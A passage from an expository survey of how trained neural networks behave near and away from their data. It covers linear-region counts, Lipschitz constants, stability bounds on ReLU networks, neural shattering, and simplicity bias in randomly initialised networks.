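If C stays the same, a large enough fall in local complexity forces the function to flatten around the data, but if C grows, the function can have few boundaries near its data and still be steep there. When the starting weights were twice the usual scale, average slope and local complexity fell together late in training. At the usual scale, the average slope sometimes rose sharply while local complexity fell. Patel and Montúfar estimated C from the weight matrices and found that its growth could account for the difference, so the bound still held.

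Patel and Montúfar also related local complexity to local rank, which is the number of independent directions in which a small change to the input changes a hidden layer. In a synthetic task with 100 input coordinates, both fell suddenly late in training, and their correlation was between 0.85 and 0.99 depending on the layer. The relationship was less clear on MNIST. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tended to make the fall happen earlier and leave fewer boundaries at the end. They prove that small weights limit local complexity, but leave open why it rises and falls during training.

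A count of boundaries has another weakness, which Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, examined in larger networks. Two neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope, and the boundary between them then hardly bends the function. They compared the number of regions along a path with what they call absolute deviation. To compute it, one draws a straight line between the function's values at the two ends of a path and takes the area between that line and the function,

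∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx,

where a(x) is the straight line. A thousand boundaries with tiny changes of slope add little to this area, while a single sharp bend can add a lot.

Gamba and colleagues keep their paths near the data. Each of the 1,024 paths starts at a training image, passes through copies of it shifted by a few pixels and returns to the start. The usual way of counting regions, which Novak and colleagues used, checks equally spaced points along a path and can miss a region that fits between two of them. Gamba and colleagues instead calculate the distance along the path to where the next neuron switches, move to that point and repeat.

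The two measures were at most weakly correlated. Gamba and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, each in seven ways that varied the share of random labels and the use of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). They also trained one of the networks in two ways on CIFAR-100, a similar collection. Across these sixteen cases, the rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.27. The measures also responded differently to changes that ought to make a function less linear, such as replacing some of the correct labels with random ones or leaving out data augmentation. The table gives the share of paths on which each measure increased on CIFAR-10.

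| Change | Network | Absolute deviation increased | Number of regions increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noisy labels instead of none | VGG8 | 100% | 0% |
| 20% noisy labels instead of none | ResNet18 | 100% | 95% |
| No data augmentation | VGG8 | 98% | 66% |
| No data augmentation | ResNet18 | 100% | 3% |

In the VGG8, a convolutional network with eight layers, noisy labels made the function bend more on every path, but every path crossed fewer regions. In ResNet18s trained with 20% noisy labels, the number of regions kept rising as width increased. Absolute deviation peaked at the width where the network could just fit every training example, then fell.

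These results weaken any inference that a function is simple because its boundaries are sparse, including the inference from region migration. They do not refute it, because Gamba and colleagues measured only paths near the data and did not compare them with paths elsewhere. In most of their networks, nearly all paths also crossed more regions after training than before. That would fit the rising phase that Humayun and colleagues describe, if the networks stopped training before the final fall.

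Humayun and colleagues associate large regions around the data, and so sparse boundaries there, with robustness. Tiwari and Konidaris suggest that a network could represent more complicated functions with the same number of parameters if its regions were concentrated on the data manifold. That may be true, but it is doubtful that training should aim for this, since batch normalization moves boundaries towards the data and, in these experiments, prevented the late gain in robustness.

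### The steepest slopes

Averages can obscure a few very steep places, so measuring those requires the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on digits. During training, the largest Jacobian norm on the training set grew by a factor of 63 in a network with a hidden layer of 256 neurons, and by a factor of 40 in one with 65,536. The layer-by-layer upper bound on the Lipschitz constant grew by a factor of 66 in the smaller network and 10 in the larger one.

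So training can make a function far steeper at some of its own training examples, even though the ellipses showed low sensitivity near training images. Both findings can be true, because the function may change little around most training examples but sharply around a few beside a decision boundary, and a single example sets the maximum. The experiments also take derivatives of different outputs. Khromov and Singh use the raw scores, which do not flatten out when the network assigns one class a probability near 1.

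Inputs from outside the training set changed the largest norm little, as with the mixtures of ImageNet photographs. When Khromov and Singh added the test set and random mixtures of training and test examples, the largest norm stayed much closer to the training-set value than to the upper bound. Adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images raised it only marginally, as did out-of-distribution inputs for the MNIST1D network. Each Jacobian of an ImageNet classifier has about 150 million entries, and calculating one for every training photograph takes almost as much computation as training the network, so they used 200,000 photographs for ResNet50.

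Together with the ellipses, this suggests that real networks are not quite like A or B. Their typical slope is lower near the data than between examples, but their steepest slopes seem to occur close to some of the data, where classes meet. This is tentative because Khromov and Singh searched mostly near the data, and even mixtures of photographs are very different from static.

### Simpler regions away from the data

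A network can also be simpler away from its data, as function B is. Humayun and colleagues took an untrained network with 18 layers and moved the centre of a neighbourhood in its input space outwards from the origin until each of the 784 coordinates was 10. Local complexity fell as the neighbourhood moved outwards, for every neighbourhood size they tried. "Away from the data" can therefore mean a region of high complexity at the same distance from the origin as the data, or a region of lower complexity much farther out.

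A network's behaviour off the manifold matters in practice for methods that follow its gradient. *RNAGenScape* (2025) describes one such method for designing messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. An autoencoder turns an RNA sequence into a point in a latent space, a space of learned numerical descriptions. The method then moves the point in the direction that increases a predicted property, such as stability, fastest, and adds random noise. After every step, another network moves the point back towards the region that real sequences occupy. The paper's stated reason is that the predictor learned from real sequences, so its gradient is more stable and meaningful near them.

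An unreliable gradient could be large and erratic, as one might expect where many boundaries are close together. It could also be close to zero, in which case the random noise would decide where the point goes. Staying near the manifold would help in both cases, so we can't infer from the success of such a method whether the predictor is steeper or flatter elsewhere.

The results don't isolate the benefit of staying near the data either. On 2,400 sequences designed for COVID-19 vaccines, *RNAGenScape* raised stability, as estimated by a separate model, by a median of 0.92, more than any of the nine methods compared with it. But the second-best method, at 0.59, doesn't account for the manifold, and it did better than four methods that do.

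### Transformers

Most of the networks in these experiments are small image classifiers, but Humayun and colleagues also examined two transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Both use a smoothed version of the ReLU and so have no exact linear regions, but one can still count the neurons whose input changes sign within a neighbourhood. One transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock), and region migration occurred as it grokked. The other, with 12 layers, learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. On a slice through three training points, the count was very high near those points after 197 training steps. After 372,759 steps, it was highest away from them, especially in the deeper layers.

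Khromov and Singh measured a vision transformer, which classifies images, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, but they could give only lower bounds on its Lipschitz constant. A transformer's attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so their slope can grow without limit as the input grows. The standard worst-case bound over the whole domain, which is computed layer by layer, is therefore infinite for this kind of network.

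These transformers are tiny by the standards of 2026, and Patel and Montúfar's 2025 experiments again used small fully connected networks. Region migration may not extend to large language models. It begins long after a network has fitted its training examples, and a model that sees most of its training text only once or a few times may never reach that stage.

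## Why training constrains a function most where data are dense

Several theoretical arguments explain why a trained network can behave differently near its data than away from them. The simplest is based on how gradient descent changes the network's first layer.

### Directions that training never changes

A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ max(0, wₖ·x − bₖ) + β.

Neuron k switches on where wₖ·x exceeds the threshold bₖ, and vₖ is the weight of its signal in the output. The gradient of the training loss with respect to wₖ has the form

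Σᵢ αₖᵢ xᵢ,

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ. The number αₖᵢ depends on the network's error on example i and on vₖ, and it is zero if the neuron is off there. Each update therefore adds a weighted sum of training inputs to wₖ.

In the earlier example, all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, so the second coordinate of wₖ never changes. The network's steepness along x₂ depends on its random initial weights.

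Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate how steep that is. Their inputs have d coordinates but lie in a flat subspace, which leaves ℓ directions at right angles to all the data. The network has m neurons, no thresholds, and starting weights wₖ with the usual variance of 1/d. Training changes only the first layer, and each vₖ stays at 1/√m or −1/√m. At an input in the subspace, the part of the gradient of f that points out of the subspace is the sum of vₖŵₖ over the active neurons, where ŵₖ is the part of wₖ at right angles to the data. Training leaves ŵₖ at its random starting value, and ŵₖ has no influence on which neurons are active at that input. The gradient out of the subspace is therefore a sum of independent random vectors. If a neurons are active, its length is at least

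√(aℓ / 2md)

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

For example, if images of 784 pixels lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, 752 directions are perpendicular to the data. If half the neurons are active, the slope out of the subspace is between 0.49 and 0.98. Neither longer training nor more examples from the subspace would change these bounds.

Smaller starting weights reduce this slope in proportion. Weight decay also reduces it by multiplying ŵₖ by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, about 37% of the slope remains after 10,000 steps and about 0.005% after 100,000. Melamed and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made it harder to change the network's answers by moving an image out of the subspace, but had almost no effect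 on how hard it was to change them by moving the image within it.

This may partly explain why the photograph classifiers that Srinivas and colleagues tested reacted more to noise perpendicular to the data manifold than to noise along it. Real images lie only roughly in a subspace, though. In MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions account for 90% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 do. Training still changes the weights along the remaining directions, but probably slowly, because the inputs hardly vary there.

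The argument also applies equally to all parts of the subspace, so it doesn't explain why a function should be smoother in the middle of the data than at the edge. To explain that, we have to consider which solutions gradient descent can converge to.

### Where gradient descent can settle

Suppose the parameters are a distance s from a minimum of the loss, in a direction along which the loss rises as ½λs². From here on, λ denotes the curvature of the loss, not weight decay. The gradient is λs, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes s to (1 − ηλ)s. With η = 0.4 and λ = 4, each step multiplies s by −0.6, so the parameters overshoot the minimum but end up closer to it. With λ = 6, the factor is −1.4, and each step takes them farther away. Gradient descent can settle at the minimum only if λ is at most 2/η, which is 5 here. When there are many parameters, the condition applies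 to the direction of greatest curvature, and researchers call a minimum that meets it stable.

In practice, the largest curvature often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

The curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters limits the shape of the learned function. A small change in a neuron's threshold shifts the output on every example where the neuron is active. If the neuron is active on many examples and its weights are large, the loss rises steeply, so the curvature is high. If it is active on only one example in a thousand, its weights can be large without adding much curvature.

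Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry turned this observation into a bound in 2021, for networks with one input that fit their training examples exactly. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended it to many inputs. With one input and squared loss, every stable solution satisfies

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

The second derivative f″ measures how sharply the function bends. A ReLU network bends only at its kinks, so the integral is a sum in which each kink contributes its change of slope multiplied by g at that point. The weight g depends only on the training inputs. It is the smaller of g⁺(x) and g⁻(x), where

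g⁺(x) = P(X > x)² · E[X − x | X > x] · √(1 + E[X | X > x]²)

and X is a training input picked at random. The formula for g⁻ is the same, except that it uses the inputs below x and their distances x − X. Taking the smaller of the two makes sense because a neuron that is active on nearly all the data differs only by a straight line from one that is active on the few remaining examples.

If the data are uniform on [−1, 1], half of them lie above 0, at an average distance of 0.5 from it, so g(0) = 0.25 × 0.5 × √1.25, or about 0.14. Only 5% lie above 0.9, at an average distance of 0.05 from it, so g(0.9) = 0.0025 × 0.05 × √1.9025, or about 0.00017. The constraint is therefore about 800 times weaker at 0.9 than at 0. With η = 0.4, the right-hand side of the bound is 2, and dividing 2 by g gives the largest change in slope that the bound allows at a single kink.

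| Position of the kink | g | Largest change of slope permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 11,600 |
| 0.99 | 0.00000018 | 11 million |
| Beyond the last data point | 0 | No limit |

The bound limits how much the function bends but not its slope, since a straight line has f″ = 0 however steep it is. It places no limit on the function beyond the last data point, although in practice networks tend to continue in straight lines there.

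Density is only a rough guide to where the constraint is strong, because the weight g(x) depends on how much of the data lies on each side of x and how far away it is. Suppose the data are uniform on [−1, −½] and [½, 1], with none in between. Then g(0) = 0.25 × 0.75 × 1.25, or about 0.23, which is more than when the data are uniform on all of [−1, 1]. A kink at 0 affects the output on half the examples wherever they lie, so training leaves little room for the function to bend in the middle of the gap.

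With several inputs, a neuron's boundary is a flat surface, and g depends on the surface's direction and its position relative to the data. g is still zero when all the data lie on one side of the surface, and it is usually largest when the surface is near the centre of the data. Nacson and colleagues conclude that larger steps push the kinks away from the centre, which makes the function flatter there.

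### Noisy labels

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, show that a stable network with one input can't memorise noise by fitting every label exactly once it has enough examples. Suppose n inputs are evenly spaced, the true function is 0, and the labels are pure noise with standard deviation σ. A function that passes through every label has to rise or fall by about σ between neighbours roughly 1/n apart. Its slope therefore changes by about σn at each example, and its total bending is of the order of σn². Gradient descent could settle on such a function only if its step size were of the order of 1/n² or smaller, so doubling the number of examples would require a step size a quarter as large.

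They also extend the bound to networks that don't fit their examples exactly. For data in [−R, R], with R at least 1, it becomes

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + R√(2L),

where L is the training loss. In any interval where g stays above a fixed positive value, this limits the total amount of bending. The network's mean squared error against the true function then falls as n^(−4/5), apart from logarithmic factors, so ten times as many examples cut the error to about a sixth. No method can achieve a faster rate for all functions with limited bending, and kernel methods, a classical family that includes some simplified models of neural networks, can't do better than n^(−2/3). The result requires the network to fit the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues checked this numerically for a wide range of step sizes but did not prove that gradient descent achieves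 it.

For data uniform on [−1, 1], the interval can be [−⅔, ⅔], which leaves out a third of the data. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) include the edges in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* and obtain a much slower rate. They prove that no method can guarantee an error that falls faster than n^(−1/2) over all of [−1, 1] for every function the bound permits. With 10,000 examples, n^(−1/2) is 0.01 and n^(−4/5) is about 0.0006, so the edges can contribute most of the error even though they hold a minority of the data.

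### Neural shattering

The edges become a greater problem as the number of input dimensions grows. Liang and colleagues study data spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For a neuron whose boundary is at a distance t from the centre, g is roughly proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2) when t is close to 1. At t = 0.9, this is 10⁻³ in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten. The share of the data more than 0.9 from the centre also rises, from 10% in one dimension to 65% in ten.

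A flat surface near the edge of the ball cuts off a small cap, and the number of caps that fit without overlapping grows exponentially with the dimension. A network can have neurons that are each active in a single cap. These neurons can have large weights and fit the noise in their caps, and the solution remains stable because each neuron is active on so few examples. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

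They prove that the gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), and that in the worst case it can't shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). In ten dimensions, halving the gap takes about 45 times as many examples even at the faster of these rates. For networks with small weights, which weight decay encourages, earlier work gives a rate of n^(−1/4) in any number of dimensions, so 16 times as many examples are enough to halve the gap.

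The bound only permits shattering, so experiments are needed to show whether gradient descent produces it. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 neurons on 512 examples of a linear function of ten inputs, with noise of variance 1 in the labels. At a step size of 0.9 and without weight decay, the curvature hovered around 2/0.9, or about 2.2. The neurons ended up active on at most about 10% of the examples, and their weights remained large. The mean squared error against the true function was about 1.1, close to what it would be if the network had memorised all the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all neurons remained active and the error was about 0.055. The step size changed too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay, but theory predicts that a smaller step size alone would loosen the stability constraint.

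### Deep and shallow data

Real data are rarely uniform on a ball. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to other shapes with a measure called half-space depth. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that can lie on one side of a flat surface through it. If the data are uniform on [−1, 1], the depth is 0.5 at 0 and 0.05 at 0.9.

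Let the deep region contain all points with a depth of at least T. A neuron can bend the function in this region only if its boundary passes through it. In that case at least a share T of the data lies on each side of the boundary, so g can't be smaller than some positive value g_min(T). The gap between training and test error is then at most

C₁ · P(depth < T) + C₂ · g_min(T)^(−d/(2d+3)) · n^(−(d+3)/(4d+6)),

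apart from logarithmic factors, where C₁ and C₂ don't depend on T or n.

The first term covers the shallow region and is proportional to the share of the data there. The proof uses the function's worst-case error in that region, so the error is limited only because few inputs fall there. The second term covers the deep region and shrinks as the number of examples grows. Lowering T makes the shallow region smaller, but it also lowers g_min(T), which increases the second term. The best guarantee comes from the value of T that balances the two terms.

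If all the data lie on the surface of a sphere, this balance is impossible, because a flat surface can separate any one example from all the others. For any labels between −D and D, Liang and colleagues construct a network with at most n neurons that fits all n examples exactly and has a curvature of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. With 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, the curvature is at most 1.003, so the solution is stable at any step size up to about 1.99. The stability condition therefore permits the network to memorise every label, however densely the examples are packed on the sphere. It restricts bending only in the interior of the sphere, where there are no data.

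Data of low intrinsic dimension are much harder to memorise. If the data are spread over several flat m-dimensional balls in the d-dimensional input domain, the bound on the gap shrinks as n^(−1/(2m+4)), a rate that depends on m and not on d. For data on lines, m is 1, and halving this bound takes 64 times as many examples. Memorising is harder here because a neuron's boundary crosses a line at a single point, however many dimensions surround the line. Caps that would be separate on a sphere become overlapping stretches of the same line.

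When data lie on twenty lines through the origin, the stability condition limits how the function bends along each line. The data-span argument can't explain this limit, because the lines can together span a ten-dimensional space, and updates to the first-layer weights can then point in any direction.

In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained networks on 2,000 examples with 50 inputs each and label noise of variance 1. When the data came from a sphere, the final error against the true function was 1.02, and most neurons were active on less than 10% of the examples. When the data came from 20 lines, the error was 0.07, and many neurons were active on 10% to 40% of the examples. In another experiment, they placed 20 lines in spaces of 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions, and the error fell at nearly the same rate in all four.

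These results apply to new inputs on the same lines. They don't limit how steep the network is at right angles to a line, which is the kind of slope Melamed and colleagues studied.

Liang and colleagues used 30,000 MNIST images to test whether the theory still describes data less regular than lines. They replaced the labels with the outputs of a fixed network plus noise, and trained a new network on the result. After 5,000 passes through the data, its errors were smaller on images of greater depth and largest on shallow images. A second network, trained on random Gaussian inputs with labels made the same way, memorised the noise within a few hundred passes, while the MNIST network took thousands to begin doing so. This second comparison is weaker evidence than the first because the Gaussian inputs were also about three times as far from the origin as the images, which could speed up training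 by itself.

### Confident classifiers

Most classifiers minimise the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where the label y is 1 or −1, or its multiclass version. The curvature of this loss with respect to f(x) is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Unlike the curvature of squared loss, which is constant, it shrinks as the network becomes more certain, and it is close to e^(−|f(x)|) when |f(x)| is large.

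A network can therefore make its minimum flat by being very confident, even if it has memorised random labels. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, take n evenly spaced inputs in [−1, 1] with arbitrary labels and construct a network that outputs γ or −γ at each input, matching the sign of its label. The curvature of the loss at this network is at most of the order of (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ), which approaches zero as γ grows. For 1,000 examples, this expression is about 450 when γ = 10 and about 0.000003 when γ = 30.

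Qiao and Wang find that stability still limits how much the function bends between the outermost uncertain examples, where an example is uncertain if |f(x)| is below a chosen threshold. The weight has the same form as g but is computed only from the uncertain examples. A dense cluster of examples therefore does little to keep a classifier's function from bending if the network is nearly certain about all of them.

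They also prove a bound on how fast the network learns. If its expected loss approaches that of the true probabilities as n grows, however slowly, then the difference shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5) in the interior of the interval between the outermost inputs for which the true answer is uncertain. This again assumes that the network fits the labels there at least as well as the true function does. In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size didn't reach the flat memorising solutions, especially when there were many examples. Something besides flatness must have kept it from reaching them, possibly the size of the weights, which stayed small enough for a separate guarantee to apply.

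### Slopes in deeper networks

All these stability bounds are for networks with one hidden layer, and most are for squared loss and full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step. Nacson and colleagues show that the limit of 2/η on the curvature also applies to stochastic gradient descent. Extending the results to deeper networks is harder. They also describe a function that no stable network with one hidden layer can approximate closely at any fixed step size, although a stable network with two hidden layers can compute it exactly. The theory also doesn't account for region migration, which appeared in deeper classifiers.

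*What training reveals about neural network complexity* takes a different approach that does cover deep networks. It measures slopes through changes in the first layer's biases. The first layer computes W₁x + b₁ before its ReLUs, so a change in b₁ has the same effect on the output as an equal change in W₁x. By the chain rule,

∇ₓf = W₁ᵀ · ∂f/∂b₁.

When stochastic gradient descent processes an example, it changes b₁ by the product of the step size, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and ∂f/∂b₁. Dividing the length of this change by the size of the product of the first two factors gives the length of ∂f/∂b₁. If this length is at most φ for every example, and W₁ stretches no vector by more than a factor of β, then the slope at every training point is at most βφ. We can therefore estimate how steep a network is near its data by recording its updates, without computing derivatives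 with respect to the inputs, although this doesn't explain why the slopes should be small.

In one experiment, convolutional networks learned to distinguish dogs from airplanes in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Corrupting up to 60% of the labels increased the total length of the normalised updates in each pass through the data, and networks with longer totals did worse on the test set.

Estimating slopes in linear regions without training points requires further conditions. The slope in a region is a sum over paths through the network, each with one neuron in every hidden layer. A path contributes only if it is active, meaning that all its neurons are on. If the active paths in a region without training points are exactly those of k training points combined, and no path is active at more than one of those points, the slope in the region is the sum of the slopes at those points. It is therefore at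 most about kβφ, provided that the active paths and slopes at the training points have stopped changing much. More general combinations of training points give similar bounds.

If no combination of training points reproduces the active paths of a region, this argument gives no bound for that region. Covering every conceivable pattern would take at least as many training points as there are paths. A network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each has a million paths, and each further layer of that width multiplies the number by 100.

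Dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, weakens this requirement because the updates then also reflect slopes for patterns that no training input produces by itself. For a classifier trained with dropout, the paper derives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that is at most on the order of the logarithm of the number of neurons times the true value. The bound still requires that every path active for some valid input is also active for at least one training example, and that the network's predictions on its training examples are never too confident. The proof also uses a variant of dropout that switches neurons off after the network has computed its output, which differs from the usual method in deeper networks.

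## Complexity measured over every possible input

A neural network with random weights is far more likely to compute some functions than others. Several researchers think this bias, which exists before training, explains most of why networks generalize.

Suppose we train a network in an idealised way, by drawing random weights again and again until they fit every example in the training set S. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce the function f, and P(S) the probability that they produce any function that fits S. The procedure then ends with f with probability

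P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

if f fits the examples, and with probability 0 if it doesn't. P(S) is the same for every f. If one interpolator is a million times as probable as another before training, it is therefore still a million times as probable afterwards.

The main argument for whole-domain measures is that a network design's preference for some functions over others, P(f), exists before there are any data, so it can't depend on them. The same design can learn digits or road signs, and P(f) is the same in both cases. It seems, then, we have to describe this preference over all the inputs the network could receive. Teney and colleagues present their explanation of generalization as independent of the training method, the objective and even the data distribution.

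### Networks with 128 possible inputs

With seven binary inputs, one can write out a function completely, as a table of 128 outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, drew up to ten billion sets of random weights, and counted how often each table came up. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, the function of rank r had a probability close to

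P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r).

By this formula, the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws and the hundredth most common about once in 8,900. If the formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

All the common functions had low compression scores. Algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest descriptions of objects, offers a reason. We can give a function of probability P a codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits, so anyone who knows the network's design can identify the function from that many bits. A probable function must therefore have a short description, which suggests a limit of the form

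P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the compression score and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The limit has a rigorous proof only for true Kolmogorov complexity. It also doesn't show that a network prefers some functions to others, only that any strong preference must be for simple ones.

Valle Pérez and colleagues then trained networks on part of the table. Error on the remaining inputs increased with the target function's compression score, and the networks did no better than guessing on truly random targets. They also checked whether real training resembles random drawing. With 118 of the 128 inputs used for training, two variants of stochastic gradient descent found individual functions about as often as an approximation to random drawing predicted, although the match was much worse when the approximation assumed smaller random weights.

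### A preference for lopsided functions

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that part of this preference exists even in a perceptron, a network with a single neuron. The perceptron has no threshold, so it outputs 1 if w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of inputs in {0, 1}ⁿ for which it outputs 1. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, independently of its size and of the signs of the other weights, then every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

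The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. With two inputs and weights of sizes 2 and 1, there are four equally likely combinations of signs.

| Weights | Inputs with output 1 | t |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 3 |
| 2, −1 | (1,0), (1,1) | 2 |
| −2, 1 | (0,1) | 1 |
| −2, −1 | none | 0 |

Each combination of signs gives a different t, and the paper shows that this holds for any number of inputs and almost any sizes.

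With seven inputs, t = 0 has a probability of 1/128, and the only function with t = 0 is the constant 0. Seven functions share the 1/128 for t = 1, and far more share the 1/128 for a value near the middle, such as t = 64. An individual function is therefore more probable, on average, if it gives nearly all inputs the same answer. Such functions have low entropy, where the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

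and p is the share of inputs with output 1. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, adding ReLU layers strengthens the preference for low entropy, under mild conditions on the thresholds.

Entropy is a crude measure of complexity, since the simple alternating table 0101… has the highest possible entropy. Entropy also doesn't account for all of what Valle Pérez and colleagues found, because among target functions with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, networks still made more errors on those with higher compression scores.

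### Random networks on a grid

Teney and colleagues extended this approach to continuous inputs. They evaluated networks with two inputs and random weights on a 64 by 64 grid of points in the square [−1, 1]², which produced a greyscale picture of each function. They scored each function's complexity by its average frequency, by the average order of the polynomials that approximate it, and by how compressible it was after they rounded the outputs to ten levels. The three scores were closely correlated.

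Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. In networks that used the hyperbolic tangent, a Gaussian curve or a sine wave instead of the ReLU, complexity rose steeply with depth and with the size of the weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying signals together raised it. The width of the layers had no effect.

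Therefore, not all neural networks are biased towards simple functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* gives similar evidence on binary inputs, where networks with hyperbolic tangent activations and large weights lost this bias as they became deeper. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It could fit its training data perfectly, but its predictions on other inputs looked random.

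The researchers then tested whether complexity before training is related to complexity afterwards. They trained networks to predict a pixel's brightness from its position, using a random 40% of the pixels in a 64 by 64 photograph. Designs that produced more high frequencies with random weights also did so after training. When the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer, the ReLU networks became simple again, while the other networks kept some of their complexity. The complexity of the trained ReLU networks had therefore depended on the exact arrangement of their weights.

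A bias towards simplicity helps only if the target is simple. In another task, the networks received a list of integers and had to decide whether the remainder after dividing their sum by M was at most M/2. The target changes more often as M gets smaller. ReLU networks fitted the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but generalized only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers had tuned the scale of the networks' signals.

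These results support the claim that a design's bias toward certain functions before training carries over to the trained network. They are weaker evidence for measuring complexity over the whole domain, because the training pixels in the photograph task are scattered evenly over the square. The grid therefore covers the data distribution as well as the whole domain, and complexity is almost the same over both.

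### Bending over the whole line

Another way to measure complexity without data is to ask how large a network's weights must be to compute a given function. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) answer this for networks with one input, one hidden layer and any number of neurons. They measure the size of the weights as half the sum of their squares, not counting the thresholds.

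A neuron v·max(0, wx − b) changes the slope by |vw| at its kink and costs ½(v² + w²). This cost is never below |vw|, and it equals |vw| when v and w have the same size. We can always make them the same size, because doubling w and b while halving v leaves the function unchanged. The cheapest version of a neuron therefore costs exactly as much as the change of slope it makes. For the whole function, the lowest possible cost is

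R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ).

The second term accounts for the complexity of straight lines. The function f(x) = x doesn't bend, but representing it takes two neurons, as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and its complexity is 2.

The integral runs over the whole line, so it doesn't require choosing a box. A kink counts the same wherever it is, whereas in the stability bound, kinks beyond the data add nothing because of the weight g.

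However, a low cost does not determine how a function behaves away from its data. Suppose the training examples are f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The lowest possible cost of fitting them is 1, and both max(0, x) and min(x, 1) achieve it. At x = 100, the first equals 100 and the second equals 1. Savarese and colleagues found a similar tie when they trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons on the same ten points, with a slight penalty on large weights. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost but learned different functions.

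Savarese and colleagues show that the obvious generalization to d inputs fails. It integrates the size of the second derivatives over a ball of radius r, divides by r^(d−1), and lets r grow. The division is necessary because a neuron bends the function along a flat surface whose area inside the ball grows in proportion to r^(d−1). They construct a bump that flattens out away from its centre, and its score tends to zero as the ball grows even though the network needs nonzero weights to compute it. Sums of such bumps can fit any finite dataset, so every finite dataset would have an interpolator with a score of zero, because averaging over ever larger balls removes the contribution of the function's behaviour near the data.

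Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found a measure that works. They apply the Laplacian (the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate) raised to the power (d + 1)/2, where d is the number of inputs. Then they take the Radon transform of the result, which gives its integral over every flat surface, and add up the absolute values of these integrals. With one input, the power is 1 and the Laplacian is f″.

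### The global Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant over the whole domain doesn't require a box either. At almost every input x, the Jacobian of a ReLU network with L layers is the product

J(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where the W's are the weight matrices and each D keeps the signals of the active neurons and sets the others to 0. A product of matrices can't stretch a vector by more than the product of their greatest stretches, and no D stretches anything, so

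C ≤ ‖W_L‖ · ‖W_{L−1}‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖.

This bound is easy to compute and holds for every input, but it is calculated as if each layer stretches most in the direction the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first signal by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave positive signals unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the bound is 100. With ten such pairs in a row, the constant is still 1 and the bound is 10²⁰. Mismatches like this may explain part of the gap of about 40 orders of magnitude that Khromov and Singh found for ResNet50.

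Even the exact constant would be hard to interpret for a classifier, because multiplying all the classifier's raw scores by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times larger without changing any predicted class.

### Samples from a very large domain

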